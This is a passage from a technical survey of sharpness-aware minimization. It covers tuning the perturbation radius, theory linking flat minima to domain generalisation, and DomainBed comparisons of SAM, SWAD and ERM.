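Setting ρ = 0 gives the curvature limit for ordinary training, and earlier experiments suggest that ordinary training nearly reaches it. SAM's limit is lower, so SAM is unstable at the minimum that ordinary training found, and the loss starts to grow exponentially. The valley is less curved higher up, so SAM stays inside it and settles at a flatter point. Zhou and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that the loss has no ridge on the straight line between the two final networks.

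The formula also suggests why decaying ρ along with η can hurt. Let x be S² as a fraction of the limit for ordinary training. Then κ and b cancel, and the condition becomes

x + (ρ/η)²x² ≤ 1

The effect of SAM relative to ordinary training thus depends only on ρ/η. SAM's limit on S is 79% of the limit for ordinary training when ρ/η is 1, 31% when it is 10, and 10% when it is 100. If ρ and η both start at 0.1 and η falls to 0.001, the ratio rises from 1 to 100 with a constant ρ but stays at 1 if ρ decays in proportion to η. The ViT-B/32 schedule lowers η a hundredfold and ρ sixfold, so its ratio rises about 17-fold. These percentages are only a rough guide to standard SAM, because the theory assumes squared loss and leaves out the division by ‖g‖.

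### Rules that adjust ρ as training goes on

A rule can change ρ in response to what happens during training instead of following a fixed schedule. Three recent methods do this using different signals.

*The gap between two losses.* *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius* treats ρ as something to learn by gradient descent. After each SAM step, the method compares the loss on a training batch with the loss on a validation batch, and changes ρ to shrink the squared difference. Raising ρ slightly would have shifted the new weights by −ηHu per unit of ρ, where H is the Hessian and u the uphill direction. The update is therefore

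ρ ← ρ + βη (L_val − L_train)(g_val − g_train) · Hu

where β is a separate learning rate for ρ, and the losses L and gradients g are those of the two batches at the new weights. If a larger ρ would have brought the two losses closer together, ρ rises. The method replaces H with a cheap approximation built from squared gradients, but it still needs four gradients per step, against two for SAM.

CIFAR has no separate validation set, so the validation batches came from the training images and both losses are measured on training data. The gap between them mostly reflects how much the last step favoured the batch it used, which makes it a weak measure of overfitting. However, the result barely depended on the starting radius. With the Adaptive SAM version, starting values from 0.01 to 2 gave CIFAR-100 accuracies within 0.4 points of each other.

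*The error of the linear approximation.* Deng and Pang keep ρ as large as SAM's straight-line picture of the loss allows. They compare the rise in loss that the slope predicts, ρ‖g‖, with the actual rise:

E = |actual rise − predicted rise| / predicted rise

In the worked example with curvatures 10 and 1, E is 0.10 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.97 at ρ = 0.5. The rule smooths E over many steps and, at regular intervals, divides it by its value at the previous update to get a ratio r. Then

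ρ ← ρ × exp(−log r / (1 + |log r|))

The rule multiplies ρ by 1.5 if the error has halved and by 0.66 if it has doubled. SAM already computes every quantity in the rule, so it needs no extra gradients.

The rule never lets ρ fall below its starting value, so that value still has to be chosen. The rule adjusts ρ in response to changes in the error and has no target level for the error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ρ started at 0.1, stayed near 0.12 to 0.15 for most of training, and often reached 0.3 after about epoch 145 of 200, whereas a decay schedule would lower ρ late in training.

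*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Rossi, Campelo and Oliveira, 2026) adjusts ρ according to the change in sharpness, measured as the rise in loss under the perturbation. The rule divides the rise at the current step by the rise at the previous step. If the ratio is 1 or more, it multiplies ρ by a fixed growth factor, and otherwise it divides ρ by that factor, keeping ρ between a lower and an upper limit. The extra computation is negligible. The rule uses only the direction of the change, so a tiny rise in sharpness changes ρ as much as a huge one. The starting radius and the growth factor still need light tuning, but the two limits hardly matter.

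The two rules that add little computation are based on opposite reasoning. Where the loss becomes more curved, Rossi and colleagues enlarge ρ to help SAM escape, while Deng and Pang shrink it to keep the approximation accurate. Near a minimum, Rossi and colleagues expect ρ to fall, but Deng and Pang saw it rise. Both methods still usually beat SAM with a fixed ρ. At most one of the two explanations can be right in general, and the gains may depend more on how well the fixed radius was chosen than on how the rule changes it.

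The CIFAR-100 results support this suspicion. The table gives test accuracy (%) for SAM with a fixed ρ, followed by SAM with each rule.

| Signal | Gradients per step | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between losses | 4 | 80.17 → 80.71 | 83.42 → 84.78 | 84.46 → 85.86 |
| Approximation error | 2 | 81.08 → 81.61 | 84.71 → 84.92 | 86.06 → 86.09 |
| Change in sharpness | 2 | 80.52 → 81.10 | 84.64 → 85.10 | 85.60 → 86.49 |

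On the two larger networks, the gain was largest where fixed-ρ SAM started lowest. The WideResNet scores span 1.3 points with a fixed ρ but only 0.3 with ρ set by a rule. Training recipes differ between studies, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but the learned radius gained 1.36 points on WideResNet and reached about the same score as Deng and Pang's fixed radius.

Deng and Pang's gains over SAM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ranged from −0.01 to 0.53 points, and several were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the learned radius and the sharpness rule each gained 0.20 points.

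The largest improvements came where the fixed radius was probably bad. Rossi and colleagues also applied their rule to Adaptive SAM. With a fixed ρ, Adaptive SAM did worse than SAM on all four of their CIFAR-100 networks, by as much as five points, although Kwon and colleagues had found it slightly better than SAM. The rule made up most or all of the difference. An adaptive rule thus seems most useful for avoiding a bad ρ when a proper search would take too much compute.

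A fixed ρ can also be far from the best when labels are noisy. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the learned radius raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.5% to 93.8%, a much larger gain than on clean labels.

### Choosing ρ for a domain nobody has seen

Under domain shift, the best ρ for the training domains may not be the best for the new one. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* argues that the new domain needs a larger radius. Its bound on the loss on new data contains the training loss plus ½ρ²λmax, and the right ρ in that bound grows with the variability of the data. Test data usually vary more than the training set, so the ρ used in training tends to be too small.

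Suppose network A has a training loss of 0.01 and λmax = 100, and network B has a loss of 0.06 and λmax = 60. At ρ = 0.05, SAM's objective, approximated as training loss plus ρ²λmax/2, is 0.135 for both. If the right radius is 0.1, the sums are 0.51 for A and 0.36 for B, so B, the flatter network, has the better guarantee.

The argument is only a heuristic. Like the bound behind SAM, it doesn't cover new domains, and nobody can measure the right radius in advance. The link between ρ and variability also rests on an assumption about how much the final weights would change if we trained again on a fresh sample. A larger ρ can make training diverge. At most, the argument justifies including larger values of ρ in the search, and we still need data to choose between the candidates.

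DomainBed's three selection rules would each judge ρ differently:

- **Training-domain validation** measures accuracy without any shift, so it has no way to reward a ρ that helps only on new domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** does measure performance under a shift, but each network trains on fewer domains than the final one, and the shift may be unlike the real one. With sketches hidden in PACS, for example, the search would judge ρ by how well networks transfer between photos, paintings and cartoons.
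- **Test-domain selection**, the "oracle" rule, leaks information, because in real use nobody has labelled images from the hidden domain.

The leak inflates scores even when ρ has no effect. Suppose six radii are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the six scores will, on average, be about 0.6 points too high. ERM has no ρ to search over, so only SAM's score is inflated this way unless ERM gets as many trials.

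Selection rules that don't use the test domain are noisy. Hiding one PACS domain leaves about 7,500 images on average, and a 20% validation split contains 1,500 of them. If a network classifies 95% of these correctly, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gains from tuning ρ. Comparing networks on the same images reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Leave-one-domain-out validation also takes more compute. With three training domains and six radii, it needs 18 runs and a final retraining for each hidden domain, while training-domain validation needs six runs.

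The evidence on whether these rules pick different values of ρ is indirect. ERM's DomainBed average varied by more than five points depending on the rule, so the rules select different networks, but ERM has no ρ. None of the studies of adaptive or scheduled radii described above compared the three rules. Anyone who has already trained a grid of radii on DomainBed could test this directly, with little extra compute, by applying each rule to the same runs and recording which ρ it picks.

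ImageNet provides some evidence on a related question, whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift. Surrogate Gap SAM was more accurate than SAM on the ordinary ImageNet test for all 12 networks in its paper. It was also more accurate in 22 of 24 comparisons on two shifted versions, ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and other damage). Choosing between the two methods by their accuracy on familiar images would therefore have picked the better one for shifted images in 22 of the 24 cases.

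Rossi and colleagues' rule raised SAM's accuracy by 0.20 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 0.22 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Both changes are close to the variation between runs. Since neighbouring radii often differ by only a few tenths of a point, validation on the training domains can probably rule out a bad ρ but not find the best one for a new domain.

### A tuning procedure

The steps below combine these results with the earlier ones on learning rate and network type. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers tested on data similar to their training data.

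1. Tune the learning rate, weight decay and batch size for ERM first. This is a convention, and it may understate SAM's gain.
2. Fix the group size m and the set of layers that SAM perturbs before searching for ρ. Evidence supports this step, because the best ρ changes with the choice of layers, and m changes the sharpness that SAM penalises.
3. Try ρ = 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and extend the range if the best value is at either end. The starting point of 0.05 and the rough doubling are conventions. The need for a wide range has evidence behind it, since Surrogate Gap SAM's best settings started at 0.04 for ResNets and at 0.6 for vision transformers on ImageNet.
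4. Keep ρ constant during training. The evidence is modest but consistent for plain SAM, where decay did harm in one study and made no difference in the other. An adaptive rule is a reasonable alternative when there is no budget for a search.
5. If SAM throughout is too expensive, use it only for the last part of training, before the learning rate gets very small, and search for ρ again with larger values included. Experiments on CIFAR support this, but they did not test unseen domains.
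6. For domain shift, choose between training-domain and leave-one-domain-out validation before looking at any result from the hidden domain. Keeping the hidden domain out of the choice is a requirement for a fair test. Preferring one of the two rules is a convention, as their effect on ρ is unknown.
7. Repeat the best two or three settings with different random seeds, and give ERM as many trials and at least as much computing time as SAM. The size of the noise justifies the repeats. If the leading radii are still within that noise, keep the one closest to 0.05, which is again only a convention.

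## Why might a flat minimum carry over to a domain never seen in training?

The usual argument is that a new domain shifts the loss surface slightly, and a network in a wide basin keeps a low loss after the shift, while one in a narrow basin does not. This holds if the shift is small and about the same size at both minima. The best-known theorems on the subject, by Cha and colleagues, bound the loss on the new domain using separate terms for flatness and domain shift. Flatness therefore improves the bound exactly as much as it would with no shift, so the theorems don't formalise this argument. Later theory connects flatness and domain shift more directly, but under stronger assumptions.

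### Two bowls and the same shift

The two bowls used earlier to define sharpness have curvatures of 100 and 1 and a lowest loss of zero. If both keep their shape in the new domain but move a distance s to the right, while the weights stay where training left them, the loss becomes ½as², where a is the curvature.

| Shift s | Loss in the sharp bowl | Loss in the flat bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
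| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |

The difference between the two bowls grows with the square of the shift. Earlier researchers had used this picture to explain why flat minima do better on fresh data from the same source, where the training and test surfaces differ slightly. A new domain changes the surface much more, so Cha and colleagues conjectured that flatness should matter more there.

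They also plotted real loss surfaces. For each hidden domain of PACS, they drew the plane through an ERM network's weights at three points in training, then mapped the training loss and the hidden-domain loss on it. The ERM weights lay near the edge of a flat region of the training loss, and their average lay near the centre of the basin on both surfaces. So the two basins seem to overlap. But the plane covers only two of about 23 million directions, and the comparison is between the edge and centre of a basin rather than between a narrow basin and a wide one.

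The assumption of equal shifts can easily fail. In the earlier model with output abx, trained on x = 1 with a correct output of 1, the minimum at (10, 0.1) is about fifty times sharper than the equivalent one at (1, 1). Suppose the input is slightly brighter in the new domain, x = 1.1, and the correct output is still 1. Both settings now output 1.1 and have a loss of 0.005. The nearest minimum is now about 0.07 away from the flat setting but only about 0.01 away from the sharp one, and this smaller shift cancels the effect of the sharp setting's higher curvature.

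A new domain can also raise the lowest loss in a basin. For example, a network that recognises giraffes by their colour will fail on black-and-white sketches however flat its minimum is.

### Cha and colleagues' two theorems

The first theorem limits the loss on a new domain for any weights w. It assumes a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples in total, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

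new-domain loss ≤ max L(w + ε) + ½ × average Div + max √( [v ln(n/v) + ln(N/δ)] / n )

- The first term is the robust training loss, the highest training loss within a distance γ of w. It is SAM's objective with γ in place of ρ.
- Div is the divergence between a training domain and the new one, averaged over the training domains. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one event, so it runs from 0 for identical domains to 2 for domains with no overlap.
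- The last term is the confidence term, the price of having only n examples. The proof covers the space of possible weights with N small balls, where N = (D/γ)^d, D is the diameter of that space and d is the number of weights. The VC dimension v measures how many different labellings the networks in one ball can produce, and the maximum is over the balls.

The proof deals with the shift and with flatness in separate steps. The shift step, which does not use w, relies on the fact that replacing one domain by another can change the average of a loss between 0 and 1 by at most half the divergence. The flatness step, which does not use the new domain, takes the weights with the highest loss on the training distribution within the ball that contains w. These weights lie within γ of w, so their loss on the training examples is no higher than the robust loss. The confidence term covers the difference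 between the training examples and the distribution they came from.

The second theorem concerns ŵ, the weights with the lowest robust loss, and compares them with the best possible weights for the new domain:

new-domain loss of ŵ − lowest possible new-domain loss ≤ [max L(ŵ + ε) − min L] + average Div + two confidence terms

The bracket is the lowest robust loss minus the lowest ordinary loss, which is small if the loss is both low and flat at some point. The divergence counts in full because the proof switches between domains twice, once for ŵ and once for the best weights.

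### Testing the theorems

Suppose network A has a robust loss of 0.3 and network B, which is flatter, has 0.1. Without any shift, B's bound is 0.2 lower than A's. If a shift makes half the divergence 0.5, the bounds rise to 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, still 0.2 apart. In the example of the two bowls, the advantage of flatness grew with the shift, but here it stays the same. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) makes this objection, calling flatness and divergence "two noninteracting terms". The theorem therefore does not support the conjecture that flatness matters more under domain shift.

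The divergence is also too coarse for the shifts that researchers care about. It depends on the largest difference in probability between the two domains over all possible events, including "this image is a sketch". When researchers hold out the sketches in PACS, that event has a probability of about 0 in training and 1 in the new domain. Half the divergence is then about 1, which is already the highest possible loss, so the bound gives no useful limit on the loss in the new domain.

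The confidence term has the same problem. Its main part is ln N, which equals d ln(D/γ). For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and 7,500 PACS images, the term is about 46 even if γ is half the diameter of the weight space, and it grows to infinity as γ shrinks to zero. Cha and colleagues concede that this is improper, because the confidence term should become ERM's as γ goes to zero, just as the robust loss becomes the ordinary loss. They attribute this to the union bound, which adds up the chances of failure over all N balls even though neighbouring balls contain almost the same networks. They add that the bound of Foret and colleagues behaves the same way.

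The proof's looseness doesn't make its conclusion false, but it matters when comparing flat minima with ERM. The same argument applies to ERM, where the bracket in the second theorem is exactly zero. Flat minima can therefore get a better bound only if the confidence term for a small ball is sufficiently smaller than the one for the whole weight space, and the confidence terms are the part the proof estimates least accurately.

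Both theorems also assume that a single function gives the correct label in every domain. This is reasonable for PACS, where a giraffe has the same label in any style. It fails for Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. Cha and colleagues note that a term for differing labels could be added without changing the rest of the proof. This would be another term that flatness does not reduce.

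*Diverse Weight Averaging* treats this distinction as central. It separates diversity shift, where the new domain contains unfamiliar inputs, from correlation shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. For an average of the weights of M networks that lie close together, it derives

expected new-domain error ≈ bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Variance here measures how much predictions differ between training runs, and covariance measures how much the runs make the same errors. Variance grows with diversity shift, so averaging helps most when the inputs are least like the training data. Correlation shift mainly increases the bias, which averaging does not reduce. In this account, the benefit of averaging depends on the type of shift, not on flatness.

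Finally, a network with a lower upper bound on its loss can still have a higher true loss. For example, network A could have a bound of 0.8 and a true loss of 0.1, while network B has a bound of 0.6 and a true loss of 0.3. *Diverse Weight Averaging* reports a similar case on OfficeHome with the art domain hidden. Adding SAM to a moving average of the weights gave flatter minima than either method alone, but no gain in accuracy. Averaging 20 separately trained networks reached 67.3% accuracy with ERM and 66.7% with SAM. The difference is small and comes from one domain, but it runs against the theorem, which would favour the flatter SAM network.

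A flat minimum can generalise poorly even when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) studied convex problems, where the loss has a single basin and theory is most complete. They constructed cases in which a flat minimum of the training loss has a loss on new data that stays above a fixed constant, while a sharp minimum generalises as well as possible. SAM can also generalise poorly in this way, as can an idealised version that follows the gradient of the true worst-case loss. These worst-case constructions don't show how typical networks behave, but they rule out any general theorem that flatness on the training data is enough for good generalisation.

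### Treating a shift as a change in the weights

To link flatness to the shift itself, we need to express the shift as a move of the weights. *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) contains a theorem of this kind, which treats the change from one dataset to another as a corruption of the weights near the minimum, plus a constant. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, start from a similar result. For any weights w, there is a change v such that

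new-domain loss at w = training loss at w + v

If v is no longer than γ, the new-domain loss can't exceed the robust training loss, and the bound needs no divergence term.

To conclude that a flatter minimum is safer, we need a limit on the length of v that comes from the size of the shift. The equation doesn't give one, because it defines v through the new-domain loss, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose that loss is 0.5 for two networks, one in a bowl with curvature 1 and the other in a bowl with curvature 100. Then v has length 1 in the first bowl and 0.1 in the second. The equation holds in both cases, and the two networks do equally badly.

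Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, derive such a limit for small changes to the input. If an input moves by at most γ, some change in the weights has the same effect on the output, and its length is at most

γ × (largest sensitivity to the input) / (smallest sensitivity to the weights)

A sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit of change in a given direction. Formally, sensitivities are singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives.

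In the model abx at x = 1, the output changes by 1 per unit of x and by up to √(a² + b²) per unit of change in the weights. The brighter input differs by 0.1, which corresponds to a weight change of 0.1/1.41 ≈ 0.07 at (1, 1) and 0.1/10 = 0.01 at (10, 0.1). These match the distances that the minimum moved. Conversely, a radius of ρ = 0.05 covers input changes of up to 0.07 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so the same ρ protects against different amounts of shift depending on how the weights are scaled.

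This result has three limitations. It relies on a linear approximation, so it covers small changes, such as slight noise or a slight shift in brightness, and the change from a photo to a sketch is far larger. If the smallest sensitivity to the weights is close to zero, the permitted weight change becomes huge and the bound is useless. And each input may need its own change in the weights, whereas SAM computes one change for a whole group of examples. The closest match would be m-sharpness with m = 1. Yoo and Yoon use the translation mainly to explain why data augmentation leads to flatter minima. Their bound for a new domain still contains the divergence term of Cha and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the weights.

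### Bounds that depend on the new domain in other ways

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, replace the divergence with a coarser distance. They divide the input space into K cells and let t be the most that the loss can vary within a cell. Their bound on the new-domain loss is the training loss, plus a distance between the domains, plus 2t, plus a sampling term. The distance compares only the share of examples in each cell, so moving examples within their cells does not increase it. They prove that sharpness, defined as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues times the squared length of the weight vector, limits t. Flatness can therefore limit how much the loss changes when a domain shift moves examples within their cells.

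The proof covers a network with a fixed random layer of ReLU units and one trained layer on top, and it assumes that the curvature of the loss changes smoothly within each cell. The bound no longer grows with the size of the network, but it is still loose. In one test Zou and colleagues set K = 1,000 with 500 training points, and at those values the sampling term alone is about five times the highest possible loss.

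Their experiments agree with the theory but don't isolate the effect of curvature. In ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, a heavier penalty lowered both their sharpness measure and the loss on shifted data. But a heavier penalty increases the curvature, and the measure falls only because the weights shrink. They also trained small networks on rotated digits, using four methods with six random seeds each. After they rescaled the sharpness values to make the methods comparable, flatter networks were more accurate on the unseen angle.

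Shin, Bae and colleagues (*Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*, 2024) point out that SAM cannot reduce the divergence term and that a minimum can be flat on the training domain but not on an unseen one. Their bound replaces the divergence with the largest gap between the training loss and any other domain's loss, measured at nearby weights where the training loss has hardly changed. Training can reduce this gap because it depends on the weights. The unseen domains aren't available, so the method imitates them by altering the training images in the direction that widens the gap. The guarantee is useful only for new domains that such alterations can imitate.

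*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) measures the shift with the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other. If one domain contains only x = 1 and the other only x = 1.1, the divergence has its maximum value of 2 because the domains don't overlap, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1. The bound assumes that the loss can't change abruptly as the inputs, labels or weights change. It adds the sharpness, the Wasserstein distance and the distance between the weights that suit each domain, so flatness and shift are again separate terms.

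Schapiro and Zhao also extended the bound to gradual domain adaptation, where a network trains itself on a series of unlabelled domains between the old one and the new one. The extended bound was asymptotically no better than an earlier bound that did not use sharpness, and its constants were worse. In their experiments on four datasets, however, networks trained on one domain and tested directly on another were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate with SAM than with Adam, a standard optimiser. The SAM runs used a learning rate ten times higher, so the uphill step may not explain the whole gain.

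### Flat on average, steep in each domain

SAM flattens the average loss over the training domains, but the loss in each domain can still be steep. Suppose the loss is |w − 1| in domain 1 and |w + 1| in domain 2. The average is 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, so it is flat around w = 0. But moving w from 0 to −0.1 raises the loss in domain 1 by 0.1 and lowers it in domain 2 by the same amount. The same kind of cancellation explains why SAM works better with small groups of examples.

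Song and colleagues call such points fake flat minima. They proved that one minimum can be less sharp than another on the average loss but have higher average sharpness over the separate domains. In a two-weight example, both SAM and ordinary training settled in the fake flat region, although a truly flat one was available. When they trained a ResNet-50 on PACS with SAM and plotted its loss in two random directions, the total loss was flat, but the losses of the individual domains were not.

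Their remedy is to take an uphill step for each training domain in turn, so that the perturbation raises every domain's loss. On DomainNet, this raised the domains' losses more evenly than repeated steps along the total gradient did. They argue that a network whose loss is flat in every training domain relies on features the domains share, which should also work in a new domain. They prove only that flatness on the average loss doesn't guarantee flatness in each domain, so the claim about unseen domains remains an assumption.

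## What happens on domain generalisation benchmarks?

On DomainBed, networks trained to find flat minima usually do better on unseen domains than networks trained with ERM. For plain SAM the average gain is only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on which ERM runs serve as the baseline. SWAD, which averages weights instead of perturbing them towards higher loss, gained two points or more over ERM. Variants of SAM designed for several training domains gained one to two points over SAM. Nearly all of this evidence comes from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. With much larger pretrained models, the choice of model matters more than the choice of optimiser, and adding SAM has sometimes lowered accuracy.

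### How SWAD works

SWAD is Cha and colleagues' adaptation of stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA trains a network as usual, then continues with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving around the basin. During this second stage it saves a copy of the weights every few epochs, then averages the copies, which brings the result closer to the centre of the basin.

DomainBed's short training runs cause two problems for SWA. A DomainNet run lasts less than two epochs, so there are few copies to average. On small datasets such as PACS, ERM reaches its best accuracy within about six epochs and then overfits, so late copies make the average worse. SWAD therefore averages the weights after every training step, and uses the loss on validation images from the training domains to decide where the averaging starts and stops. It checks this loss at regular intervals, every 100 steps on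 most datasets:

- Averaging starts at the first check whose loss is no higher than the loss at the next two checks.
- Averaging stops at the first check from which six checks in a row show a loss more than r times the starting one. Cha and colleagues set r to 1.3, or 1.2 for VLCS.

Suppose the validation loss falls to 0.20 at step 400, rises to 0.21 and 0.23 at the next two checks, and then climbs slowly. SWAD starts averaging at step 400, and with r = 1.3 the loss threshold is 0.26. If the loss first exceeds the threshold at step 900 and stays above it for five more checks, SWAD returns the average of the roughly 500 sets of weights between steps 400 and 900.

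SWAD averages weights during ordinary training without affecting it, so it needs no second gradient. The extra validation checks make a run 7% to 27% slower than ERM.

Cha and colleagues tested SWAD's two changes to SWA separately on PACS and VLCS. SWA's mean accuracy on unseen domains was 81.6%. SWA averages weights over a fixed range, the last 1,000 of 5,000 steps, and including every step in that range raised accuracy only to 81.7%. Choosing the range by validation loss, but saving weights only every 100 steps, gave 82.2%. Both changes together gave 83.0%. So part of SWAD's advantage over SWA comes from leaving out overfitted weights, which is a form of early stopping.

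### SAM and SWAD against ERM

The table gives Cha and colleagues' accuracies (%) on unseen domains. The first ERM column contains DomainBed's published scores, and the second contains scores from Cha and colleagues' rerun.

| Dataset | ERM, DomainBed | ERM, rerun | SAM | SWA | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
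| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 43.3 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 66.9 |

When these results appeared in 2021, SWAD's average of 66.9% was well above the previous best, CORAL's 64.5%. SWAD's gains over the rerun ERM varied by domain. On PACS, it gained 6.3 points on cartoons and 5.9 on sketches, but nothing on photos, where both methods scored about 97%. On DomainNet's quick doodles, the hardest domain, accuracy rose only from 13.9% to 16.1%.

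SAM helped on VLCS and OfficeHome, but on TerraIncognita it scored 2.8 points below the published ERM baseline and 4.5 below the ERM rerun. Excluding TerraIncognita would raise SAM's average lead over the rerun from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

### How much of SAM's lead depends on the baseline?

Cha and colleagues credit SAM with a 1.2-point gain over ERM, comparing SAM's 64.5% accuracy with DomainBed's original 63.3% for ERM. DomainBed trained ERM for only 5,000 steps on DomainNet, which Cha and colleagues found too few to converge. When they tripled the number of steps, ERM's accuracy on DomainNet rose by 3.1 points.

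Their appendix also attributes the rise in ERM's average to a redesigned hyperparameter search, which needs 396 training runs per method instead of about 4,142. DomainNet accounts for about 0.6 points of the 0.9-point rise. The longer training and the new search were introduced together, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

According to the appendix, runs on DomainNet lasted 15,000 steps, and SAM went through the same redesigned search as the rerun ERM. SAM has no separate step count, but it very probably had the longer training too. The fair comparison is then SAM's 64.5% against the rerun ERM's 64.2%, a difference about as large as the noise between runs, and SAM used twice the computation. SWAD's lead over ERM also falls, from 3.6 to 2.7 points, but remains well above the noise.

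Later papers often reuse these scores, so a score that appears in several tables may rest on a single set of runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, copied SAM's 64.5% from Cha and colleagues and compared it with an ERM average of 63.9%. That average seems to combine old and new runs, since three of its five dataset scores match DomainBed's originals while the DomainNet score, 43.8%, is close to the longer runs. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, list the same SAM scores and standard errors. Song and colleagues took the PACS scores of 20 rival methods from earlier papers.

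SAM had a somewhat larger lead in an independent rerun. In *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network with nine optimisers on the five DomainBed datasets and NICO++. Across all six datasets, Adam, DomainBed's default optimiser, averaged 65.6% and SAM 66.4%. Without NICO++, the averages were 63.3% and 64.1%.

On TerraIncognita, SAM scored 45.7% and Adam 44.4%. Cha and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but the 1.3-point difference here is barely larger than the standard errors. ERM and SAM scores on this dataset each vary by more than two points between studies, so neither ranking is reliable.

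Part of SAM's lead may also come from Adam being a weak baseline. AdaBelief and AdaHessian, two optimisers that aren't designed to find flat minima, averaged 66.2% and 66.3%, almost the same as SAM. But SAM did better when Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared methods by training time. The table shows averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and NICO++.

| Optimiser | Steps | Training time (s) | Accuracy (%) |
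|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,000 | 1,614 | 76.3 |
| Adam | 10,000 | 3,050 | 76.2 |
| Adam | 15,000 | 4,479 | 77.3 |
| SAM | 5,000 | 3,326 | 77.1 |
| SAM | 10,000 | 6,507 | 77.6 |

Training with SAM for 5,000 steps beat training with Adam for 10,000 steps by 0.9 points, in roughly the same time. Adam overtook that SAM run only when trained for 15,000 steps, which took about a third more time.

### Does better accuracy at home carry over?

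SAM might help on unseen domains only because it helps on all new images. To check this, Cha and colleagues set aside a fifth of the images in each PACS training domain as an in-domain test set, and measured accuracy on both that set and the unseen domain. They repeated each run three times.

| Method | In-domain accuracy (%) | Unseen-domain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 |
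| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| SWA | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |

SAM's in-domain gain of 0.8 points was statistically significant, but its gain of 0.2 points on the unseen domain was not. CutMix, which trains on images made by pasting together pieces of other images, almost matched SWAD in-domain but did significantly worse than ERM on the unseen domain. In this test, accuracy on familiar domains poorly predicted accuracy on a new one.

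When Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test, SAM reached 85.6% on the unseen domain against 85.3% for ERM. They mark this gain as significant in their table but call it insignificant in the text. It is probably insignificant, since ERM's standard error is 0.4 points.

SWAD generalised better to new domains than SAM and found flatter solutions. Cha and colleagues measured flatness by the average rise in loss around each solution, on the training domains and the hidden domain of PACS. The rise was usually smaller for SAM and SWA than for ERM, and it was smallest for SWAD in every comparison. They point out that average accuracies on DomainBed rank the methods in the same order, with SWAD first, then SWA, SAM and ERM.

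This match supports their argument, but it covers only four methods. The measure also suits some methods better than others, because it samples random directions near the weights, while SAM trains against the steepest one. CORAL, which does not seek flat minima, had the same average accuracy as SAM.

### Why did SAM make SWAD worse?

Training with SAM and then averaging the weights with SWAD gave 65.5%, against 66.9% for SWAD with ordinary training. If flatness were all that mattered, the combination should have done at least as well as SWAD alone. CORAL combined with SWAD reached 67.3%, the best result in the study.

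Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM restricts how much the weights vary during training, so averaging them helps less. They didn't measure this variation, so the explanation remains a conjecture, though it agrees with the OfficeHome result in *Diverse Weight Averaging*.

A simpler explanation for much of the drop may be that SAM alone already did worse than ERM on TerraIncognita. Adding SAM to SWAD lowered its score by 4.7 points on that dataset, by 0.6 to 1.0 points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, and not at all on DomainNet. TerraIncognita therefore accounts for two thirds of the total drop.

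Zhang, Fan and colleagues' results suggest why SAM does badly on TerraIncognita. On held-out images from the training domains, ERM scored 93.6% and SAM 88.9%, so SAM had not learned the camera locations it was trained on well. In their experiments, SAM did worse than ERM at every ρ they tried. Averaging the weights from different steps of a poorly fitted run would not repair the fit. Cha and colleagues also used default hyperparameters for the combination of SAM and averaging, so retuning might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

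### Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 adapt SAM for domain generalisation. All three were tested with DomainBed's held-out-domain protocol and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

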